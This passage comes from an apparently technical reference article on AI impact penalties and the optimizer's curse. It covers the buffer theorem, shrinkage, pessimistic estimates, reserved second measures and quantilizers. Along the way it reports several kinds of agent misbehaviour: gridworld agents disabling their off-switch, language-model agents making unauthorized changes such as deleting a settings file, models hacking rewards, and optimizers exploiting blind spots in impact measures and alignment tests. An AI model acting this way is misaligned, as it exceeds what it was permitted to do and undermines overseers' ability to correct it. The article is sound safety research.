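|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 104.45 | 0.00 |
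| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 124.05 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 5.38 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The two methods with an adjustable λ exceeded the limit in five of eight cases. In all five, they incurred higher costs than an agent that only imitated the dataset, even though they were meant to limit costs. One would expect this if optimization had selected for underestimated costs. But the table doesn't include the estimates, so other failures of offline training could also be responsible.

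Tao, Xiong and colleagues write in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) that naively trained agents often exploit gaps in an offline dataset. Their method generates unfamiliar and unsafe actions, then deliberately overestimates their costs and underestimates their rewards. In terms of impact penalties, this lowers u/M for the plans the designers know least about.

Not every learned cost leads to underestimation. *OSIL* (2026) infers costs from examples of undesirable behaviour, and in three tasks the inferred costs matched the true costs of the trajectories in the dataset. This check used existing trajectories, so the inferred costs could still be very wrong for behaviour that an optimizer selects. However, in two other tasks, agents trained on the inferred costs had low true costs. They earned less reward than agents trained on the true costs, so the errors seem to have made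 them too cautious.

### How far these results apply to impact penalties

Studies of constrained reinforcement learning support one part of the argument quite well. When training favours actions with low estimated costs, the agent can systematically underestimate the costs of the resulting behaviour, even in simple environments and with standard methods.

But these are errors in predicting the total cost, since the environment in the simulated tasks reports the exact cost of each step. If the designers had left a hazard out of the cost function, both the estimate and the average over 1,000 episodes would omit it, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that costs reported in the real world may be inaccurate, but their experiments don't include such inaccuracies.

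An agent that keeps training in its environment can correct some of its estimation errors, but not specification errors. If it enters a hazardous area because it expected a low cost, it observes the cost and raises its estimate. These methods can also raise the penalty again, while Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure only lowers it. Researchers compared estimated and true costs for the policy the agent had at the time, so they didn't test whether an agent selects plans with underestimated costs first as a penalty falls.

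### A penalty that increased damage

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provides some evidence about specification error. In its experiments, agents move around a grid where patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and a separate score records damage to other patterns. Green patterns are fragile and stay the same unless something disturbs them. Yellow patterns keep changing because cells called spawners produce new growth at random.

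Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The results below are for levels with spawners where the agent had to remove patterns.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
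| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The yellow patterns change at random, so their score is about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone. Compared with that baseline, agents without a penalty did almost no damage to the patterns, while agents with a penalty weight of 0.5 or 1 destroyed most of them. The penalty counted natural growth as impact, so an agent could reduce its measured impact by clearing the growth away.

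The rows of the table, from top to bottom, show roughly what happens as the penalty falls. At 1.5 the agent does almost nothing, and at 1 it starts doing its task but also destroys the yellow patterns. An operator who needed half the task done would stop lowering the penalty at 0.5, where the damage is even greater. The penalty did reduce damage to the green patterns, so someone who checked only those would have thought it was working.

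The comparison is imperfect, because each row describes a separately trained agent, and the penalty increased during training instead of falling. The effect also depended on the task. When agents had to create patterns, damage to yellow patterns stayed near 0.1 at weights of 0.5 and 1. In levels without spawners, a heavier penalty consistently reduced damage. For the removal task, damage fell from 0.27 with no penalty to 0.10 at a weight of 2, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.53. The serious harm occurred where the measure had a known flaw, and Wainwright and Eckersley had expected this simple penalty to do badly in changing environments.

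Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested in SafeLife the following year, doesn't penalize an agent for growth that would have happened anyway.

### Whether trained agents maximize the penalized reward

Turner now rejects an assumption behind his earlier work on impact penalties, that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He argues that rewards change the agent's network during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so an agent trained this way doesn't necessarily pursue reward or rank its plans by it. If he is right, a trained agent might never adopt the plan with the highest u/M, and it might keep habits it learned at one penalty weight after the weight has changed.

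The results from SafeLife support him on this point, and they show that a perfect maximizer of the penalized reward is a poor model of the agents trained there. If clearing yellow patterns brought the measured impact below that of doing nothing, as Wainwright and Eckersley's explanation implies, then clearing them should have been at least as attractive at a penalty weight of 1.5 as at 1. But at 1.5 the agent became almost inactive. Wainwright and Eckersley say that in levels with spawners the large and seemingly random penalties drowned out the reward signal. In another set of levels, where agents only had to reach an exit, penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2 reduced the success rate from 64% to 7% and 3%, without reducing damage to the green patterns.

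Turner's objection is weaker against the selection of underestimated costs. The agents that Gao and Wu studied didn't have to aim for low cost estimates, because the training algorithm adjusted their policies towards actions with lower estimates. As a result, the policies came to reflect the errors in those estimates. Training on a measure of impact could have the same effect on an agent that has no concept of the measure.

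Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries, though, so the effective number of plans is smaller. In the earlier example with ten harmful plans among 10,000, an agent that tried 100 plans at random would probably miss all ten. But if an operator retrained it at twenty weights, with 100 new random plans each time, it would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. Lowering the penalty slowly could therefore give the agent more opportunities to find a blind spot. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real agents don't explore at random, and one that has learned to do nothing under a heavy penalty may explore very little.

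An agent that uses a model of the world to search through plans, and scores each one by u − λM, does maximize the penalized reward as far as its search allows, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

### Tests with language-model agents

Language-model agents now use email, calendars and computer files, where side effects are easy to observe. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on these agents has mostly examined side effects during evaluation rather than training. The paper compares ways of training agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained agents learned to ask the user for clarification on new tasks with an ambiguous contact.

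*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks in which a program checks every change an agent makes against a list of authorized changes. Across 2,211 runs with 11 language models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, or 4.1% excluding tasks where the agent should have asked for clarification. For example, an agent might correctly reply to a customer's email but also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem. Models with similar success rates differed by up to 16 percentage points in how often they made unauthorized changes.

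*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in programming, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy up files, and three of four products deleted an old settings file. These evaluations show that useful agents still cause side effects, but the researchers didn't train the agents with an impact penalty, so there is no measured impact to compare with the true impact.

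*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train language models under scoring rules that awarded points for some outcomes and deducted them for others. To vary the penalty, the researchers multiplied the deductions by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20. They recorded how many known loopholes in the rules the models found and how quickly the models found a valid one. However, the deductions were for specific outcomes listed in advance, and the experiment did not measure the gap between measured and true side effects.

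SABench could support a direct test, because its checker detects every unauthorized change. Researchers could train agents with a penalty from a less complete detector, lower the penalty until the agents did their tasks, and use the full checker as a hidden score.

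## The reply that catastrophic plans are measured as far more impactful

An impact measure can be inaccurate for many plans and still keep an operator safe, as long as it assigns every catastrophic plan far more impact than the plans the operator would accept. Turner's main defence of lowering the penalty weight depends on this gap. If the gap is wide enough, the operator can lower the weight until the agent becomes useful and stop there, with the penalty for every catastrophic plan still exceeding its reward.

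### The buffer theorem

TurnTrout makes this precise in a theorem with four quantities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

- M_cat is the lowest measured impact of any catastrophic plan.
- M_sat is the highest measured impact of any satisfactory plan, leaving out plans that some other plan beats on reward without a higher measured impact.
- u_low is the lowest reward the operator would accept.
- u_high is the reward of the best satisfactory plan.

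A catastrophic plan earns at most 1 and has a measured impact of at least M_cat, so the agent would rather do nothing whenever

λ > 1/M_cat

Now suppose the agent is following a plan with a reward below u_low. Switching to the best satisfactory plan would add more than u_high − u_low to its reward and at most M_sat to its measured impact. The agent therefore abandons every unsatisfactory plan by the time

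λ = (u_high − u_low)/M_sat

If this weight is higher than 1/M_cat, the agent becomes useful before any catastrophe can be its best choice. Dividing one weight by the other gives the width of the safe range:

1 + α = (M_cat/M_sat) · (u_high − u_low)

TurnTrout calls the sequence of plans α-buffered when the range is at least this wide. In the post's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the measured impact of the reasonable plans, and the best reasonable plan earns 0.3 more than the worst. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, α is 2. If reasonable plans have a measured impact of 1, the agent is useful by the time λ falls to 0.3, and no catastrophe is optimal until λ falls to 0.1.

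An operator who halves λ at each step can't jump over the safe range, because the top of the range is three times its bottom. An operator who knows all four quantities could set λ to 0.2 directly instead of lowering it gradually. TurnTrout presents this as the surprising part of the result.

The post also gives a tighter bound. A catastrophe has to beat the satisfactory plans as well as doing nothing. If the worst satisfactory plan earns 0.4, a catastrophe can add at most 0.6 to that reward and must add at least 9 to the measured impact, so it can't be optimal above a weight of 0.6/9, or 0.067. The safe range then spans a factor of 4.5. (The post calls this 4.5-buffering, but by its own definition α is 3.5.)

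Turner later applied the theorem to the repaired version of attainable utility preservation. He wrote that the penalty only has to be about ten times as large for catastrophic plans as for the most impactful reasonable plan. If so, an operator who starts with a large λ and slowly lowers it until the agent is reasonably helpful is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. The figure of ten depends on a decent spread of rewards among satisfactory plans. If the spread were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a tenfold gap would be too small for the guarantee to hold.

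### What designers can leave unknown

The theorem requires much less than an accurate measure. The measure may rank the reasonable plans in the wrong order, and it may score a disaster no higher than a far smaller one, provided both scores stay above M_cat. Nobody has to list the available plans or work out the order in which they become optimal.

Errors in the reward for catastrophic plans don't invalidate the bound either, because it already assumes that a catastrophe earns the maximum reward of 1. This is useful because designers are unlikely to know how much a flawed reward overvalues plans they have never thought of.

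An error shared by all plans doesn't matter here either, since it leaves the ratio M_cat/M_sat unchanged.

### How much error the gap tolerates

All the impacts in the theorem are measured impacts. Suppose true impacts have the tenfold gap in TurnTrout's example, and the measure is accurate except on one catastrophic plan. If it underestimates that plan's impact threefold, M_cat falls from 10 to 3.3, the two weights become equal at 0.3, and the guarantee no longer holds.

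Designers who know more about the rewards can tolerate a somewhat larger error. The table, calculated for this reference, assumes that satisfactory plans earn between 0.4 and 0.7 and have a measured impact of at most 1.

| Method | Width of the safe range | Underestimate that removes the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, comparing catastrophes with doing nothing | 3 times | 3 times |
| Penalty, comparing them with the worst satisfactory plan | 4.5 times | 3.3 times |
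| Penalty, comparing them with the best satisfactory plan | 9 times | 5 times |
| Rising impact cap | 10 times | 10 times |

The last row follows from TurnTrout's comment that under a cap, the buffer is just the ratio between the impacts of the first catastrophe and the first reasonable plan. An operator worried about errors in the measure therefore has a reason to prefer the cap.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a similar result that accounts for error. In its system, several weaker AI models score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores for a safe default action. Let B be the most that any action can gain over the default, and κ the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Then every penalty weight of B/κ or more is safe. If the scores contain errors that add up to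 at most σ, the required weight rises to B/(κ − 2σ), where κ is now the smallest penalty that error-free scores would give any harmful action. The error counts twice because it can affect both the harmful action's score and the default's.

With B = 1 and κ = 10, a total error of 3 raises the required weight from 0.1 to 0.25, and an error of 5 removes the guarantee. The formula only helps designers who can put an upper limit on the error.

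Both κ and M_cat are minimums, so they are sensitive to noise. The guarantee depends on the catastrophic plan that the measure underestimates most, even if the measure is right about catastrophic plans on average. For example, in the normal model of random errors, let every catastrophic plan have a true impact of 10 and let the log errors have a standard deviation σ_ε of 0.5, as in the accurate case. The lowest measured impact among ten catastrophic plans is then typically about 4.6, which shrinks the safe range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.4. Among a thousand, the lowest is about 2, and no safe range remains.

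The threefold margin runs out at about 44 catastrophic plans, and the fivefold margin at about 900. With σ_ε = 1, as in the noisy case, five catastrophic plans use up the threefold margin. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they come from placing every catastrophe exactly at the edge of the gap. If most catastrophes have a true impact of 1,000, only the mildest ones matter.

### Without the guarantee

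Even without the guarantee, a satisfactory plan can still become optimal before a catastrophic one. The theorem has to cover the worst possible set of rewards and impacts, and most sets are more favorable. Noise also lowers the measured impact of some satisfactory plans, which makes them optimal earlier.

To see how much this helps, suppose that satisfactory plans have a true impact of 1 and a reward of 0.7, while catastrophic plans have a true impact of 10 and a reward of 1. Their log errors are independent and normally distributed, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to one of these plans. A catastrophe then comes first only if the measure underestimates it at least seven times as much as every satisfactory plan. The chances below were calculated for this reference.

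| Satisfactory plans | Catastrophic plans | Chance that a catastrophe comes first, σ_ε = 0.5 | The same, σ_ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | below 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.07% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | practically zero | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | practically zero | 22% |

With ten satisfactory plans, a thousand catastrophic ones and σ_ε = 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds, but the chance of a catastrophe is still less than one in a thousand. The reply is therefore stronger than its theorem implies when errors are moderate and normally distributed. It is weak when errors are large and catastrophic plans greatly outnumber satisfactory ones. Blind spots weaken it further, because they give a few catastrophic plans a far lower measured impact than any reasonable plan, however small the ordinary errors are.

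### A bad first plan and a catastrophic one

The theorem and the argument about underestimated plans can both be right because they concern different outcomes. In the earlier four-plan example, the operator needed a reward of at least 0.5 and got plan C, with a true impact of 20, instead of B, with a true impact of 4. Suppose the designers regard an impact of 25 or more as catastrophic, so only D, at 30, qualifies. C is then the best satisfactory plan on the measured values. It has a measured impact of 2 and earns 0.2 more than the minimum reward. Dividing D's impact by C's measured impact and multiplying by C's extra reward gives (30/2) × 0.2 = 3.

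The example therefore has the same threefold buffer as TurnTrout's. The guarantee holds and the operator avoids D, but the agent still follows a plan with five times the side effects of the plan a correct measure would have selected. For a household robot, this might mean several broken vases instead of one, which the owner can notice and fix.

If the designers had set the threshold for catastrophe at 20, C would count as catastrophic. The lowest measured impact of a catastrophic plan would then drop from 30 to 2, which is less than B's 4, and there would be no buffer. Whether the measure's error on C is tolerable or disastrous therefore depends on how much harm the designers can accept.

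*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* offers a way to distinguish catastrophes from lesser harms. It compares an agent's expected performance with two reference values: what people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and what they would have if the state of the world bore no relation to their preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's performance falls from the first value toward the second, as a fraction of the gap between them. In the paper's gridworld, the values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that lowers the expected value to 7 causes a loss of about 10%, and one that lowers it to 2 causes a loss of about 74%. A robot that knocks over a vase causes only a tiny loss on this scale.

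The maximum true impact of the first useful plan depends on the smallest share of true impact that the measure captures for any plan. In TurnTrout's example, an operator who lowers λ slowly has a useful agent by the time λ reaches 0.3. At that weight, no plan with a measured impact above 1/0.3, or about 3.3, is better than doing nothing. If the measure captures at least half of every plan's true impact, the first useful plan has a true impact of at most 6.7, which is below the catastrophic level of 10. If the measure captures only a tenth for some plans, the limit rises to 33, and the first useful plan could be catastrophic.

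Overman and Bayati prove a general version. If every action's penalty is at least c times its harm, a weight of B/(cε) or more rules out all actions with harm of ε or more. This condition is easier to meet than a gap, because it allows small harms to have small penalties. But it still has to hold for every action, including those nobody has examined.

### What would support a gap in practice

Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* gives a reason to expect a gap in measured impact between catastrophic plans and others. According to the conjecture, the best plans for badly chosen goals tend to be catastrophic because gaining power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. If catastrophes nearly always involve a large gain in power, a measure that detects such gains will assign them a high impact, even if it misses other effects. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an agent that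 values harming people for its own sake and so wouldn't need power as its motive.

Tarsney (2025) examines the premise about power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The paper finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but says the claim may have little predictive value, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it. This is a particular problem here because a tenfold gap requires a scale as well as a ranking.

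*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) indirectly supports this reply. It describes conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from extraordinary competence in pursuing a flawed objective. A coding agent for an energy grid that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The paper also proves that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. These results make it more plausible that ordinary useful plans and catastrophic ones differ greatly in true impact. They don't show that a given measure captures the difference, or that lowering λ limits an agent in the right way.

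For some tasks, satisfactory plans could have as high a measured impact as catastrophic ones. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that a useful system might need to have a large impact, for instance to protect people from other AI systems. Attainable utility preservation doesn't distinguish good large impacts from bad ones.

Schimpf and Fluri call Turner's guarantee a very promising direction, but note that the agent has to learn its auxiliary values before the penalty works properly. Values learned in a training environment may be wrong in the real world, and an agent that learns them in the real world may cause harm before it has learned enough. The gap therefore has to exist in the values the agent has learned by the time it first acts outside training, as well as in the exact measure. They add that uncertainty accumulates when an agent predicts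 delayed effects, which suggests that the errors could be largest for slow catastrophes.

The gridworld with an off-switch allows a small direct test. With Turner's original formula, the agent disabled the switch at every penalty weight low enough for it to finish the level. The repaired formula did better, but the gridworld allows very few plans.

For a realistic agent, researchers could build a simulated environment, collect many plans known to be catastrophic, and compare the lowest measured impact among them with that of the reasonable plans. The average would be of little use, and random sampling would not be enough. If the measure did not underestimate the impact of any of 300 randomly chosen catastrophic plans by a factor of three, researchers could be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about 1% of catastrophic plans. But an agent with a thousand catastrophic plans might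 still have up to ten whose impact is underestimated that much.

A search for catastrophes with a low measured impact would be more informative, especially if the researchers repeated it with more computing power. If the lowest impact they found kept falling, they could estimate when it would reach that of the reasonable plans. If it levelled off well above them, that would be good evidence for a gap. Experience with ordinary mistakes is a poor substitute for this search. Overman and Bayati adjust their penalty weight according to the harm they observe, and they acknowledge that this is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which may not occur until the agent is in use.

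## Ways to correct for the underestimate

Designers who can't show that such a gap exists can still try to remove the underestimate, or at least estimate its size. The standard statistical remedies for the optimizer's curse work well against random errors but poorly against blind spots.

### Shrinking measured impacts towards the average

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about the options, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the normal model of the first useful plan, this takes a simple form. If μ_I is the average of ln I over the useful plans, the expected ln I of a plan with measured impact M is

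μ_I + b(ln M − μ_I), where b = σ_I²/(σ_I² + σ_ε²)

The factor b is the share of the variance in ln M that comes from differences in true impact. It is 0.8 in the accurate case and 0.2 in the noisy case. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

When a typical useful plan has a true impact of 100, the first useful plan out of a thousand has a measured impact of about 3.7 in both cases. Shrinkage corrects this to 7 in the accurate case and 52 in the noisy case, so an operator willing to accept an impact of 10 would deploy the agent only in the accurate case. The true impact can easily be twice or half the corrected figure, and even in the accurate case there is about a 23% chance that it exceeds 10.

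*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that selection does not bias such corrected figures. Each corrected figure is a plan's expected impact given all the measurements, and the choice of plan depends only on those measurements, so the chosen plan's figure is right on average. The proof requires the assumed distribution of true values to match the real one.

Shrinkage often leaves the choice of plan unchanged. If the measure is equally noisy for every plan, a plan with a lower M always has a lower corrected impact, so a rising impact cap allows the same plan first with or without the correction. The correction changes only how much impact the operator expects from that plan.

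Under a falling penalty, the correction can change the order of plans even when their noise is equal, because reward matters too. Suppose one plan has a reward of 0.6 and a measured impact of 3, and another has a reward of 1 and a measured impact of 6. The first has the higher u/M. In the noisy case, their corrected impacts are 50 and 57, close enough that the second plan's higher reward puts it ahead. With a thousand plans in the noisy case, the first useful plan has slightly more side effects after the correction, about 1.3 times below typical instead of 1.9. This is the right trade for an agent that maximizes reward minus expected impact, but it may surprise an operator who expected the correction to make the agent safer.

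### When some measurements are noisier than others

Unequal noise also changes the ranking of plans under a cap. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others have labels that may be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the accurately labeled box is the best choice.

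Suppose σ_I is 0.5, a typical plan has an impact of 100, and σ_ε is 0.5 for familiar plans and 1 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar plan with a measured impact of 20 then has a corrected impact of about 45. An unfamiliar plan with a measured impact of 5 has a corrected impact of about 55, so the familiar plan ranks first even though its measured impact is four times as high.

This could greatly change what an agent does. In the earlier example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar plans, the first plan the agent adopted was unfamiliar about two thirds of the time. Correcting the impacts lowers that to about 3%, according to a calculation made for this reference.

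The formula also assumes that the log errors average zero in each group. *Decision System Engineering* points out that when estimates have different biases, selection favours options that look good because of bias as well as noise. If the measure typically misses half the impact of unfamiliar plans, designers need to double those plans' measured impacts before shrinking the estimates.

### Shrinkage in practice

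Technology companies use shrinkage to correct the results of A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and adopt the version that does best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 167 experiments that Meta later repeated. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12%, and a version that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same factor b to changes in an AI agent's prompts that developers adopted because they had scored well. The noise in those scores was larger than the real differences between changes, so the correction was substantial.

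Mudd and colleagues' improved version of shrinkage would be risky for an impact measure. Suppose true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, but their method reduces an estimate of 2 to 1.1 and an estimate of 10 only to 9.6. This makes sense at Meta, where a few product changes have unusually large effects. But an extremely low measured impact may come from a blind spot in the measure, and the method would leave it almost uncorrected.

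Better estimates may not lead to better choices. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner. In its simulations, no single correction was best for every purpose. Uncorrected averages were best for choosing a winner, while corrections improved the estimate of the winner's value mainly when the options were similar. In the noisy case, too, the error in the estimate is large but the choice causes little loss. Shrinkage is therefore most useful to an operator deciding whether to deploy the agent at all.

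### Errors in the correction itself

In an A/B test, researchers can calculate the noise in each result from the number of users and how much they vary, but designers of an impact measure have no similar way to calculate the size of its specification error. They can't infer it from the spread of measured impacts either, because the spread is the same in the accurate and noisy cases. To estimate it, people would have to judge the true impact of some plans and compare their judgements with the measured impacts. If those judgements were reliable, fifty randomly chosen plans would be enough to estimate σ_ε to within roughly 10%.

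Yudkowsky objects that this kind of correction assumes a correct prior and correct variances. If either contains a large flaw, an agent that searches widely enough will probably find it.

The Laplace errors discussed earlier show how this can happen, because they look much like normal errors in ordinary tests. Suppose the errors are Laplace, an agent searches a million plans in the noisy case, and designers correct the result with the normal formula. They would conclude that the first useful plan has about 14% of a typical plan's impact, when it really has about 70%. The correct calculation for Laplace errors never gives an estimate below about 70% of typical, however low the measured impact. The designers' error grows as the agent searches more plans.

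This correction works less well for blind spots. In the earlier example with ten blind-spot plans among 10,000, fifty randomly chosen plans would probably include none of the ten, so designers would conclude that no correction was needed. Even if they used b = 0.8 as a precaution, with a typical impact of 50, the estimated impact of the ten plans would rise only from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the agent would still adopt one of them first.

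Shrinkage is still useful because it corrects the kind of error that designers have measured. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the kinds they haven't measured, which matter more as the search widens.

### Pessimistic estimates

Instead of an expected impact, designers can use a deliberately high estimate, as in the upper confidence bounds for learned costs. For log errors, this means replacing M with

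M · eᵏˢ

where s is the uncertainty in ln M and k sets the degree of pessimism. If s is the same for every plan, the adjustment multiplies every measured impact by the same factor, and the agent adopts the same plans in the same order at lower penalty weights. Pessimism changes the choice only when the measure is visibly more uncertain about some plans than others. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, measured at 20 and 5, the familiar plan comes first if k is above about 2.8.

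The right k depends on how many plans the agent considers. To be 95% sure that no plan out of a thousand has a true impact above its pessimistic estimate, designers would need a k of about 3.9, or about 5.3 for a million plans. With a thousand plans, the pessimistic estimate for the first useful plan is about 26 in the accurate case and 180 in the noisy case, compared with typical true impacts of 7 and 52. An operator with a limit of 10 would reject both plans, although the first is probably acceptable.

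Designers can be pessimistic only about uncertainty they can detect, and disagreement between several networks can't reveal a flaw in the formula they all calculate. In the room of a hundred vases, an agent using relative reachability knows few routes at first, so its networks might disagree about the impact of breaking vases. Once they have learned the routes, they will agree that breaking all hundred has less than twice the impact of breaking one. With the estimation error gone, the networks no longer give designers a reason for pessimism, but the specification error is as large as before.

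Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about AI systems whose uncertainty about human values is meant to make them cautious where they might be wrong. As such a system learns more, it may become certain about a faulty definition of those values and then have no reason to be cautious. A system pessimistic enough to avoid this might never act. Its designers would then be tempted to exempt plans that seem safe, and the system's search could find flaws in the exemption.

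Designers might do better by basing s on how different a plan is from the ones they have tested. They can calculate this difference without knowing what the measure omits. This approach would flag a plan that involves the fuse box if all the tests involved walking across the living room, but it would miss a harmful plan that resembles the tested ones in every feature the designers compared.

### Measuring the chosen plan again

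An operator can keep a second impact measure out of the agent's objective and apply it only to the plan the agent chooses. If the two measures' errors are independent, the agent's search does not favour plans whose impact the second measure underestimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second measure's errors then still average zero for the chosen plan.

In the noisy case, a reserved measure with the same amount of noise would typically read about 52, while the agent's own measure reads 3.7. Any single reading may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but most would be high enough to reveal a problem.

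Designers may have to make the agent's measure less accurate in order to reserve a second one for checking plans. If all the errors came from limited data, splitting the data equally between the two measures would double each one's error variance. In the accurate case, the first useful plan's true impact would then be about a twelfth of the typical impact instead of a fourteenth, which is a small increase to accept for an unbiased check.

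The check becomes biased when the operator uses it to reject plans until one passes. Suppose the operator rejects any plan that scores above 10 on the reserved measure and makes the agent choose again. If every candidate is like the first, with a true impact around 52, about one in fifteen will pass. A plan can pass because its true impact is unusually low or because the reserved measure underestimates it, and with this much noise, underestimation is the main reason. The plan that passes would typically have a reserved measurement of about 6 and a true impact of about 36.

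A misleading pass would have been unlikely if the operator had tested only one plan and given up if it failed, but retrying makes one almost certain. Mudd and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that researchers who test one change repeatedly and keep only the favourable results need an additional correction for selection.

Rejection still helps, since the true impact fell from 52 to 36. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of AI systems are aligned with their designers' goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of the others. If developers discard every system that fails and train new ones until one passes, they end up with an aligned system half the time. If they instead train a system to pass the test, and it can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, the chance probably stays near 10%. The benefit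 of discarding failures depends on the test and on how common aligned systems are. If only 1% are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance to 2%.

Putting both measures into the agent's objective has a similar drawback. If the penalty in the noisy case used the geometric mean of the two measures, the first useful plan would have a true impact of about 44, somewhat better than 52. But its measured impact would be about 9, an underestimate by a factor of five, and the operator would have no independent measure left to detect the error. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on detectors, says that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

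### When both measures have the same blind spot

Two impact measures built by the same people are unlikely to have independent errors. If the correlation between their log errors is 0.5, the reserved measure would typically give about 14 for the first useful plan in the noisy case, instead of the 52 it would give with independent errors. With a correlation of 1, it would give 3.7, the same as the agent's measure.

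Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that separate data doesn't solve this problem. They examined studies that use a statistical model to find a better policy, then a model to estimate the improvement. Some researchers train the second model on different data to avoid the optimizer's curse. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which both models are accurate on past data, yet the estimated benefit can be arbitrarily large when the real one is zero. This happens because the models share a bias that is small for past decisions and large for the decisions the new policy would make.

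They also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual kind of evaluation still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 published papers they examined, 53 relied on such evaluations.

Their preferred alternative is to use real outcomes from cases where the new policy would have made the same choice that someone made at random. The closest equivalent for an impact penalty would be to run the chosen plan in a test environment and have people examine everything that changed. People also overlook some effects, but these are less likely to be the same ones that a formula omits. An operator who instead used relative reachability to check attainable utility preservation could miss a subagent's effects, because neither measure counts them when the baseline restarts.

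### Searching less hard

The remedies so far are meant to improve the estimates. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposed an agent that doesn't automatically pick the best-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this design, called a quantilizer. The agent starts with a distribution of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans a person might carry out, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

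The design comes with a guarantee about side effects. Let γ(x) be the probability of plan x under the trusted distribution. Because the quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the distribution and scales up what remains, it chooses x with a probability P(x) of at most γ(x)/q. True impact is never negative, so

Σ P(x) I(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x) I(x)

A quantilizer's expected true impact is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted plans have an average impact of 2, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has an expected impact of at most 20. The proof does not use measured impact, so the guarantee holds even if the measure misses an entire kind of harm. Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

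The table below shows the results of applying a quantilizer to the earlier example with ten blind-spot plans among 10,000, assuming that the trusted distribution gives every plan equal probability and that the penalty is heavy enough that plans with the lowest measured impact rank first.

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing a blind-spot plan | Expected true impact | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
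| 1 (random choice) | 0.1% | 51 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 16 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 101 | 5,100 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 51,000 |

Picking from the top tenth of plans is better than either extreme. It uses the measure's accuracy on ordinary plans and rarely selects a plan whose impact the measure underestimates. A smaller fraction makes the outcome worse, and at a fraction of 0.001 only the ten harmful plans are left.

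Best-of-N sampling from the trusted distribution gives a similar guarantee. Each plan's chance of selection is at most N times its probability in the distribution, so N takes the place of 1/q.

### What a quantilizer costs

Weaker search also loses some of the real reduction in side effects. In the accurate case, a plan from the top tenth typically has a true impact of about 24, compared with 7 for the top plan out of a thousand, so an operator with a limit of 10 would have done better with ordinary selection.

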